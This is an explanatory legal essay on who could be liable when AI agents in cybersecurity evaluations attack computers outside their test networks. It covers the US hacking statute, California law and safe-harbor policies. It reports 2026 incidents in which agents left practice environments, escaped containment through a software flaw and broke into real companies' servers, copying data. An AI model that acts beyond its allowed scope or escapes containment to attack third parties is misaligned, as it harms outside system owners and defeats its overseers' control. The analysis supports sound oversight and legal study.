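# Legal liability for unauthorized access by AI agents during security evaluations

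## What a security evaluation is and who could be liable

A security evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release, and so do specialist firms and some governments. The tests normally take place on machines built for the purpose, but in 2026 several tests reached machines that belonged to outsiders.

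In a simplified case, an evaluator tells a model to break into a practice machine and bring back a secret piece of text. The model cannot reach the practice machine, so it searches more widely, finds a real company on the internet with the same name as its fictional target, breaks in and copies data. The company never agreed to any test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a very similar incident in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). If a person had done this, it would be clear whom to sue or prosecute. But here people ordered an attack on one machine and software attacked another, so liability could fall on the model's developer, the firm that built the exercise, or no one.

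### Agents, flags and practice networks

The software in such a test is an agent, meaning an AI model that is connected to tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. In its joint work with other countries, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, similarly defines an agent as something that uses a language model to reason through a problem, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. In a hacking test, the main tool is a command line. The agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. In the incidents that Anthropic later assessed, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, far too long for a person to approve each step.

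Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, a format evaluators took from competitions for human hackers. The evaluator sets up a machine with a security weakness, stores a secret text (the flag) on it, and gives the agent a fictional scenario. The agent passes if it returns the right text. *Cybench* (2024), an early set of such tests, took 40 tasks from four competitions. Without hints, the models of that year finished only tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Anthropic began its own cybersecurity evaluations with Cybench in February 2025.

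Evaluators could soon learn too little from puzzles of this kind, which lack realism and complexity and represent defenders' monitoring poorly (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). AISI and others therefore built practice networks, or "cyber ranges", which imitate the systems of a whole organization. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) distinguishes the single challenge of a puzzle from the long chain of steps across connected machines that a range requires. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, offers eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately planted a way in.

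Two features of these exercises matter for the law. First, Anthropic pointed out that evaluators add realistic details on purpose, so an agent can't tell from a server's realistic appearance alone that it has left the exercise. Second, the tasks are open-ended. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents gave the agent a goal but prescribed no method and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The agent had therefore been told to attack, and the only boundary was a network that people assumed was closed.

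Attacking a practice machine is lawful because its owner has agreed to it. Lawyers call this permission authorization, and it is valid only if it comes from someone with the right to give it. An evaluator can authorize attacks on its own practice machines but not on a stranger's server, regardless of what the prompt told the agent about its environment.

### Why labs switch the safeguards off

Publicly available models have safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters (often called classifiers) that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Labs often test without some of these. If a filter stopped the agent at its first suspicious command, the test would measure the filter and reveal little about the model. The lab wants to know what the model could do without the filter, partly to decide how strong the filter has to be. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)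 gives the same reason, and adds that test conditions should reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

The EU's code of practice for AI also obliges the companies that sign it to test in ways that avoid understating a model's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's examples of how to do this, including more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning. The list does not include switching off filters, but a model that refuses a task will score below its ability. A lab could cite the code as evidence that testing a model at full strength is normal and responsible.

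"Safeguards off" can describe different conditions, and a court would want to know which applied. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, it had removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but left the models' safety training in place. OpenAI (2026) ran its test without the classifiers it uses in public products, on models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests. AISI, as a trusted tester, can turn off a developer's classifiers itself.

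A claimant could argue that the defendant had a working precaution and turned it off. Anthropic has conceded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. The lab's answer is that a test with the filters on would not have measured capability, so the fair question is what protection replaced them. That answer seems right, but it makes the defense depend entirely on containment, and Anthropic itself wrote that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

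### Who could be a defendant

The lab, the company that develops the model under test, is the first candidate for liability. It has the money to pay damages, it decides who may use the model without safeguards, and it usually knows most about what the model can do. In Anthropic's incidents, the lab also supplied the prompt.

An evaluation partner is an outside company or public body that builds or runs the test. The security company Irregular was the partner in Anthropic's incidents, and it also tests OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success on one of its test suites rose from 27% with an earlier OpenAI model to 59% with the newer one. Scores like these could matter in court because they show what a lab and its partner knew about an agent's abilities before the next test.

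Who did what varies from test to test. When AISI ran its own evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models and AISI, a government body, decided what the network would allow. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told The Register that existing laws in America and Europe probably make the "operator" of an AI system liable for the damage it does. That is plausible, but with both a lab and a partner involved, it is not obvious which was the operator.

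Suppliers could also be liable. Some build the test itself. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises practice networks that the company designs, hosts and manages for labs and governments, and includes a testimonial from AISI. Others make ordinary software that becomes part of the system containing the agents. OpenAI's test environment relied on Artifactory, an outside vendor's product that stores and distributes software packages, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in it.

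Individual staff could also be defendants, including the engineer who configured the network, the researcher who started the run, and the manager who approved it. Acting as part of one's job is not a general defense to a crime or a civil wrong. Claimants usually prefer to sue the employer because it can pay. Prosecutors have more reason to pursue individuals because a company cannot be imprisoned.

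The agent cannot be a defendant, because a court can hear a case only against a legal person. American federal statutes normally use "person" to mean human beings and organizations such as companies and partnerships, and a model is neither. It has no property from which to pay damages, and no one can serve papers on it. Legislatures could in principle make AI a legal person, as they did with companies, but Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against doing so.

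In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else and whose acts can bind them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. So the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs does not automatically apply to a lab and its software. A claimant would have to persuade a court to extend the rule or identify something a human did wrong.

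### Crimes, civil wrongs and states of mind

A public prosecutor brings a criminal case, which can end in a fine or prison, and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the injured party usually sues for money or a court order to stop the conduct, and only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Government bodies can also bring civil cases, for instance under consumer protection law. The same event can lead to both kinds of case, and a defendant acquitted of the crime can still lose the civil suit.

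Most crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. In an ordinary break-in, one person supplies both at the same moment, but in an evaluation the two can be separate. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya considered that what OpenAI's models did would probably count as prohibited conduct under the main US hacking statute if a human had done it, but that no individual operator had directed it. People had made their decisions earlier, when they wrote the prompt, set up the network and removed the filters. A prosecutor would have to find the guilty state of mind in those decisions, or in what someone did after noticing that the agent was misbehaving.

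Four states of mind recur in the statutes and case law. The definitions below broadly follow the Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many American states have drawn on.

| State of mind | What it means | An example from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person aims at the act or result | An engineer points the agent at a real company to see whether it can get in |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | An engineer sees that the agent is inside a real company's server and lets it run |
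| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | An engineer suspects that the network has an opening and starts the run anyway |
| Negligence | The person misses a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed and dealt with | An engineer never checks whether the network has an opening |

The distinction between recklessness and negligence matters most for evaluations. Recklessness requires that the person was aware of the risk, while for negligence it is enough that they should have been. Serious crimes rarely rest on negligence, but many civil claims do. Lawyers quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits to depend on whether the lab that created, tested or deployed the agent took precautions against foreseeable harm. They added that each new incident makes it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

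Courts can also treat willful blindness as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who strongly suspects that an agent has reached the internet and therefore tells staff not to open the logs would meet this test, but one who never thinks of the logs would not.

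All these tests concern human minds. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects investigators to care whether an agent understood that its target was real, because this bears on foreseeability and supervision. But it warns that the answer does not by itself settle any legal standard of intent. It is also hard to determine what an agent understood. Anthropic first wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation, then withdrew that claim in September as too strong. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no court had addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

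A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes to it the acts and thoughts of its people. In American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1909. English criminal law starts from a narrower rule, under which a senior person must have had the guilty mind. Attribution is harder when no single employee knew enough. For example, one engineer may know that a network has an outside connection, while another knows that an agent with a hacking task is about to run on it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, but other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty mind by combining the knowledge of employees who were each innocent. Combining the engineers'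 knowledge is even harder to justify if they work for different companies. A company is ordinarily liable for an employee's carelessness but not for an independent contractor's.

### Three test setups

How the agent reached the internet affects which state of mind a claimant or prosecutor might be able to prove, and against whom. Lowenstein Sandler treats the 2026 incidents as separate kinds of failure with different implications for liability, and objects to the common reading of them as a single series of increasing severity.

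In OpenAI's test, the agents broke out of an environment that the evaluator had tried to seal. Intent and knowledge therefore seem unlikely. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape. Whether OpenAI was reckless is less clear. It was testing how good the models were at advanced attacks, so it had some reason to question whether its own containment would hold, but a lab can't fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. The supplier of the faulty software is also most likely to be drawn into the dispute in this kind of case.

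In Anthropic's incidents, everyone wrongly believed that the environment was sealed. According to its prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic attributed the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The natural claim is negligence. Anthropic has itself named precautions that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. To show recklessness, a claimant would need evidence that someone at either company suspected the connection was open and went ahead anyway.

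AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools. It therefore cannot claim ignorance of the connection, but knowing that an agent can reach third parties' systems is different from knowing that it will attack them. AISI stated that it did not anticipate an attack. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved, which comes closer to describing recklessness than anything in the other two accounts. Its best defense is that open internet access was common practice among evaluators. Common practice helps a defendant in a negligence case but does not decide it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, a US appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

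Common practice is already changing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) sets conditions for every organization that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Partners should run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and check that the isolation works before each one. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its declared scope. A partner that accepts those terms and then leaves a connection open will find it much harder to argue that nobody had thought of the risk.

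## The American hacking statute and the intent it requires, 1986 to 2022

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main US statute against hacking. Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in 1984, covering a narrow set of government and financial computers. It rewrote the law in 1986 and gave it its present name. Later amendments extended it to almost every computer on the internet and, in 1994, gave victims a right to sue.

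For evaluations, the most important change Congress made in 1986 was to replace "knowingly" with "intentionally." The 1984 law had punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. Congress changed the word in the offense of taking information and also used "intentionally" in a new offense of causing damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, quoted the Senate Judiciary Committee's reasons. The committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. It worried that the old wording might cover someone who had accidentally gotten into another person's files, and it wanted prosecutors to concentrate on people who clearly meant to gain access without permission.

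### Taking information

Section 1030(a)(2) is the basic hacking offense. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond it, and obtained information as a result. The information can come from a financial institution's records, a federal agency or any "protected computer".

A protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, read this to mean effectively any computer connected to the internet. Since 2001 the definition has also included computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. Breaking into a server in Frankfurt from California can therefore violate the CFAA.

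The offense does not require damage, so copying a customer list is enough. A first offense normally carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

### Three ways of causing damage

Section 1030(a)(5) contains three damage offenses, all of which define damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Deleting records or knocking a server offline fits this definition well, but copying a file fits it poorly because the original usually stays intact.

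| Offense | Conduct | Mental state for access | Mental state for damage | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command that causes damage | The offense does not require access | Intent | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorization and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
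| (a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intent | None stated | 1 year |

The listed harms include $5,000 of loss in a year, interference with medical care, physical injury and damage to ten or more computers in a year. The maximum sentence under (a)(5)(A) rises to 20 years if the offender causes serious injury and to life if the offender causes death.

The mental state for damage becomes easier to prove from (A) to (C), but (B) and (C) still require the access itself to be intentional. Suppose a man deliberately breaks into a hospital's server and accidentally crashes it. He has committed the offense in (C) if the hospital suffers a loss, even if he took every care to avoid a crash. Now suppose his program reaches the same server through a mistake in his network settings. Even if he was reckless about those settings and the damage is far worse, neither (B)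 nor (C) applies unless the prosecutor can show that he intended the access.

A prosecutor who relies on (a)(5)(B) must first identify an access without authorization that somebody intended. The lower standard, recklessness, applies only to the resulting damage. Cohen and colleagues pass over this distinction in their alert on the 2026 incidents. They quote the provision in full, but write that it has a "built-in recklessness standard" and that a company which disables safeguards while keeping an outside connection could face exposure under it. Recklessness about containment does not satisfy the requirement of intentional access.

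The offense in (A) does not require access, since sending a command is enough. But the defendant must have intended the damage, so the offense is hard to apply to an accident.

### Attempts, conspiracies and government work

Subsection (b) punishes anyone who attempts or conspires to commit one of these offenses. Neither charge makes intent easier to prove, because an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it, and a conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. Two companies that agree to attack a practice network they control have not agreed to do anything unlawful, even if they carry out the attack carelessly.

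Subsection (f) exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by federal, state and local law enforcement agencies and by American intelligence agencies. It does not list private labs or foreign governments' testing institutes. A lab under contract to the FBI might argue that its test was the bureau's own activity, but it would still need to show lawful authorization. Congress wrote no general exemption for security research. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy limits prosecutions of good-faith researchers but did not change the statute.

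### The Morris worm

The case closest to an evaluation that goes wrong involved Robert Tappan Morris, who was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell in the fall of 1988. He had found weaknesses in the software of the early internet. To demonstrate how poor its security was, he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

Morris did not want the worm to disrupt anything, partly because disruption would have made people notice it. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. Programmers could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He released it on November 2 from a computer at MIT to hide his involvement. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check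 machines for copies, so copies piled up much faster than expected and machines around the country crashed.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and the two sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late. The worm had reached universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris, and the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

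The offense then applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorized use, causing at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to both the access and the harm, so the government had to prove that he intended both. The government replied that a comma separated the two parts, so "intentionally" applied only to the access. The Second Circuit found the comma inconclusive and turned to the statute's legislative history.

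The judges relied mainly on the 1984 version, which had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress stated the mental state only once, next to the access. Morris reasonably argued that other parts of the statute repeated a mental state because they used two different ones, so a single mention could still cover both. But this did not explain why the 1984 version had repeated the same word. Some committee statements also supported him, including one that described the new offense as "malicious damage", but the court gave more weight to the provision's wording and purpose. Congress had raised the standard to protect people who entered a computer by accident, and that concern did not apply to a person who broke in deliberately and did more harm than he planned.

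Congress rewrote the damage offenses in 1994 and 1996, but the ruling still matters. The present (a)(5)(C), like the older text as the court read it, requires the access to be intentional but states no mental state for the damage.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as guidance for AI cases because the worm caused damage without further direction from its creator. The comparison is good for damage but much weaker for access, because Morris built the worm to break into other people's computers. He did not choose each machine, and the court did not require him to, so a defendant who releases software against computers in general cannot escape liability by saying that he had never heard of a particular victim. An evaluator who aims an agent at one practice machine is in a different position, at least if the evaluator really believed that the agent could not reach anything else.

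### What counts as authorization

Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded the access he already had, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the same network. This mattered because the damage offense covered only access "without authorization", as (a)(5)(B) and (C) still do. The court rejected the argument because permission to use one computer on a network did not extend to the others. The worm had used ordinary network programs in ways unrelated to their intended function, and it had guessed passwords on computers where Morris had no account.

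Cases are harder when the person who gave permission may not have had the authority to give it. The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, concerned Power, a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 Power offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. With its users' consent, it posted invitations through their Facebook accounts, and more than 60,000 emails went out. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power stop and then blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

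The court held that Power did not violate the CFAA at first, because it could reasonably have thought that the users' consent gave it permission. Facebook's letter ended that permission. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box but is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. The key does not entitle him to return. Power likewise needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which controlled the servers. Amazon's later lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent also raises the question of whether a user's consent is enough without the site owner's.

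Under the decision, a person violates the CFAA by accessing a computer without permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked permission. Breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself. Neither is getting around a block on an internet address, because the user may not notice the block or may think a roommate caused it.

Throughout the opinion, the judges considered whether Power knew that it lacked permission, as well as whether it meant to access Facebook's computers. They had strong evidence that it knew, including internal emails about evading the block. If other courts take the same approach, a defendant who honestly believed that the owner had agreed would have a defense even though the access was deliberate. That defense fits the Senate committee's concern with people who meant to enter without permission, and it would help an evaluator who had good reason to think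 that every machine within reach belonged to the test.

The court also held Steven Vachani, Power's chief executive, personally liable, because the promotion was his idea and he controlled it. Company officers are generally liable for civil wrongs they authorize, direct or take part in.

The Supreme Court interpreted the statute's limits on authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, though he was allowed to use it only for police work. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the justices ruled 6–3 in his favor in June 2021, in an opinion by Justice Barrett. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

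The Court described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer or a particular area inside it. Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the decision as settling that the CFAA is a law against trespass. He was not neutral, having urged a narrow reading on the Court, but the conclusion follows from the opinion. Kerr also noted that one footnote suggests authentication, such as a password check, may be the deciding factor, while another leaves open whether a contract or written policy can also bar access. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also describes remaining uncertainty about barriers other than code, such as cease-and-desist letters.

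In *hiQ*, the data company hiQ Labs used automated software to collect information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. After *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The court distinguished computers open to the public, computers that require permission the user has, and computers that require permission the user lacks. LinkedIn's profiles were open to the public, so hiQ had no access restriction to bypass.

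The court in *hiQ* did not finally decide the CFAA issue, because at that early stage hiQ had to raise only a "serious question" about it. The decision is also compatible with *Power Ventures*, since Facebook required people to register and log in, while anyone with a browser could see the LinkedIn pages.

An agent that exploits a security flaw or uses someone else's password to enter a private server has gone through a closed gate on any of these readings. A database accidentally left open to the internet without a password is a harder case. The reasoning in *hiQ* would help the defendant, because no technical barrier exists. But the owner never meant to publish the data, and Kerr argues that what counts as a real barrier depends partly on shared social understandings of what is private. Courts could reasonably go either way. In both cases, a claimant must still prove that the access was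 intentional.

### Suing under the CFAA

Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The violator need not have been convicted of a crime, but the claimant must prove every element of the underlying offense. Someone who can show only that a company was careless has no claim under the CFAA, though they might have one under state negligence law.

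The claimant must also show one of five harms. Four involve medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, or certain government computers. The other, usually the natural choice for a business, is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss means the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, plus revenue lost or other costs incurred because service was interrupted.

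Suppose that an intruder copies an online shop's customer list and deletes some of its orders. The shop adds up its costs as follows.

| Cost | Amount | Counts toward the $5,000? |
|---|---:|---|
| 30 hours of staff time tracing the intrusion, at $80 an hour | $2,400 | Yes |
| An outside investigator | $1,800 | Yes |
| 10 hours restoring the deleted orders, at $80 an hour | $800 | Yes |
| Sales missed while the site was offline | $500 | Yes |
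| Later sales lost because customers no longer trust the shop | $20,000 | Probably not |

The items that count come to $5,500, so the shop can sue. If the intruder had only copied the list, leaving nothing to repair, the total would be $4,200 and the claim would fail, even though the theft of the list may have been the worst part of the incident.

Staff time alone can qualify as a loss. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit found a loss because Facebook's employees had spent more than $5,000 worth of time analyzing and responding to the campaign. *Van Buren* has made this less certain. The Supreme Court described the civil remedy as aimed at "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and the Ninth Circuit noted in *hiQ* that LinkedIn had not alleged any. A defendant could therefore argue that the cost of investigating simple copying is not a loss. In a real break-in, the claimant seems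 to have the better argument, because the statute's definition of loss expressly includes the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage.

A claimant who relies only on the $5,000 loss threshold can recover only economic damages and has to sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The U.S. Code lets only the government add up losses from a related course of conduct across several computers, so three small firms that each lost $2,000 in separate intrusions would struggle to meet the threshold.

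Since 2001 the subsection has also barred claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. This protects a supplier whose product contained the flaw that an intruder used. A lab might try to use the bar by arguing that a complaint about an unsafe model is a complaint about badly designed software. That argument would probably defeat a CFAA claim based only on the model's design, but it should not defeat a claim that the lab intentionally accessed the victim's computer. The bar does not affect claims under state law, because it applies only to actions under this subsection.

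### An update that went wrong

A company can access a computer without any employee logging in to it. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a federal case in Georgia, arose from a radio promotion over the Memorial Day weekend of 2020. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), the owner of a 2011 Porsche alleged that a satellite signal from Sirius XM delivered a faulty software update. His car's communications unit began restarting almost continuously, which damaged equipment and drained the battery. He sued Porsche on behalf of many owners. Porsche responded that the complaint did not show that Porsche, rather than Sirius, had intended to send anything to the car.

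In September 2021 the judge let the CFAA claim proceed. In his view, intent under the statute required only that the access not be a "careless or inadvertent mistake", and the owner needed to allege only that Porsche had sent or facilitated the update. He also refused to assume that buying a car with a satellite antenna meant consenting to software updates. He dismissed the negligence claim but allowed one for trespass to personal property.

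The word "facilitated" is useful to claimants in AI cases because it suggests that a company can be responsible for automated access that another company's equipment carried out. But the judge was deciding only whether the complaint could go forward, and at that stage courts assume that the alleged facts are true. Porsche said it could prove that it had no means of updating the units remotely. The question never reached trial. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2023), the parties proposed a settlement under which Porsche would pay up to $7,500 for repairs to each affected car.

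*Bowen* also does not help establish liability for access that nobody intended. The owner argued that the update reached the intended cars and then malfunctioned. An agent that leaves a practice network and enters a stranger's server has reached the wrong computer, and if a configuration error was the cause, the defendant can cite the judge's exception for careless mistakes.

Another court dismissed a similar CFAA claim in *Fish*, a 2022 California case in which car owners complained that software updates had reduced their batteries' capacity. The court reasoned that the owners had not spent money on repairs and that reduced value alone was not a loss under the statute. It added that the manufacturer already had access to the systems, so the alleged damage did not make that access unauthorized. The owner of an outside server would not face this second problem, because neither a lab nor its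 partner would have had any access to begin with.

### California's broader statute

States have their own hacking laws, and California's is especially relevant because many AI companies are based there. Section 502 of its Penal Code, also called the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, allows both criminal prosecution and civil claims. The California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) makes it an offense to knowingly access a computer system and, without permission, alter, damage, delete or otherwise use data. The official digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 22* (2009) also lists taking or copying data and disrupting a computer system.

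The mental state in California's § 502 is broader than in the CFAA. The statute uses "knowingly", the word that Congress removed from the federal information offense in 1986 for fear that it would catch people who stumbled into someone else's files. Section 502 also does not require unauthorized access. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit repeated its view from *United States v. Christensen* that the statute "merely requires knowing access", and the violation can lie in what someone does with the data afterward. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* draws the same distinction from *Christensen*. Someone with a valid password who copies data without permission can therefore violate § 502 even if *Van Buren* protects him from the CFAA.

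Another part of § 502, subdivision (c)(7), applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" any computer. The CFAA's information offense does not include the phrase "causes to be accessed." The phrase helps a claimant when software made the entry, because the claimant can argue that the company caused the access without having to establish that the agent's act was the company's own.

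Section 502 is also more favorable to claimants. An owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. Shouse Law Group, a law firm, lists the cost of checking whether data was altered among the recoverable losses, along with reasonable attorney's fees. A court may award punitive damages for a willful violation, but only if the claimant proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. The online shop with $4,200 in investigation costs could therefore sue under California law, even though it could not sue under the CFAA.

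The statute would still require proof of knowledge. A company that did not know its agent had left the practice network can argue that it neither knowingly accessed anyone else's computer nor knowingly caused the access. That argument is much harder to make about anything the agent does after an employee reads the logs and lets the run continue.

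## Promises not to prosecute or sue security researchers, 2018 to 2026

The CFAA has no exemption for security research, so people who look for flaws in other people's computers rely on promises from prosecutors not to bring charges and from system owners not to sue. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbor if it protects people who keep to stated conditions. In 2018 the disclose.io project began offering companies free standard wording for a safe harbor. The Justice Department followed with a policy for federal prosecutors in 2022.

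Evaluators who keep an agent on their own practice network don't need a promise that they won't be prosecuted or sued. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Park and Albert, who concluded that research "that only accesses your own devices" does not violate the CFAA. A promise matters once the agent enters someone else's system, but few existing promises cover that.

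### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should no longer charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was intended to be, good-faith security research.

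The definition of such research has three parts. The person must enter the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The work must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". And the resulting information must be used mainly to protect the class of devices or online services to which the accessed computer belongs, or the people who use them. The manual gives one example of bad faith, looking for security holes in order to extort the owners, but prosecutors can find bad faith in other motives too.

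The department took this definition from the Register of Copyrights' October 2021 recommendation on exemptions to section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Register's advice. The exemption for security research also requires the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device or have the permission of the system's owner. The department did not copy this condition, which makes sense because a researcher with the owner's permission would rarely need protection from the CFAA. Without the condition, the policy can in principle cover uninvited research on a stranger's server.

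Under another condition in the manual, which may matter more to evaluators, the department will not charge anyone with access "without authorization" unless the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Prosecutors can prove this knowledge with a written warning, a technical barrier the defendant encountered, or the defendant's own statements. The condition applies to the offense of taking information and to the two damage offenses that require access, but not to the offense of deliberately sending damaging code.

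Federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section before charging anyone under the CFAA. The section also advises on what counts as good-faith research. Prosecutors who want to go against its written recommendation must first inform the Deputy Attorney General's office, and they need that office's approval if the charge is that the defendant exceeded authorized access. An AI agent that strays into an outside system normally has no authorization there to exceed, so in most evaluation cases prosecutors would only have to inform the office.

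The manual still contained this policy in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022. Cohen and colleagues report that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order targets illegal access, so it does not by itself make protected research a crime. But the manual already directs prosecutors to weigh deterrence more heavily in a "new or expanding area of criminal activity", and the order gives them a reason to put AI agents in that category.

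### What the policy leaves open

The Justice Department wrote the policy only to guide its lawyers, and the manual states that the policy creates no enforceable rights. A defendant therefore cannot have a case dismissed by showing that the prosecutor ignored it. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), point out that the policy "could change tomorrow". Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a later Attorney General could withdraw the policy and still prosecute an intrusion from 2026.

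State and foreign prosecutors can bring charges under their own laws, such as California Penal Code § 502, even if the Justice Department declines to prosecute. The department may even decline a case partly because another jurisdiction is likely to prosecute it effectively, which is one of the factors in its manual. In Britain, reformers have proposed adding a defense for researchers to the hacking statute, which would give defendants an enforceable right that they don't have under the American policy.

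The policy also has no effect on civil liability under the CFAA, as an article on Mondaq noted soon after the announcement. An affected organization with enough losses can still sue a researcher whom prosecutors have decided not to charge. The article also questioned how much the policy would change the department's approach to criminal cases.

### Whether a stray evaluation counts as research

A lab's agent might leave a practice network, enter a company's server and copy files, and the lab might then ask prosecutors to treat the whole exercise as good-faith security research.

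The lab would have to show that the access was solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The definition's wording favors the lab because it refers to "a security flaw or vulnerability" without stating that the flaw must be in the computer accessed. The flaw under investigation could be a model that can break into companies, or safeguards too weak to stop it. Labs also test to prevent harm. Anthropic said it does safety testing before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do (Fortune, 2026).

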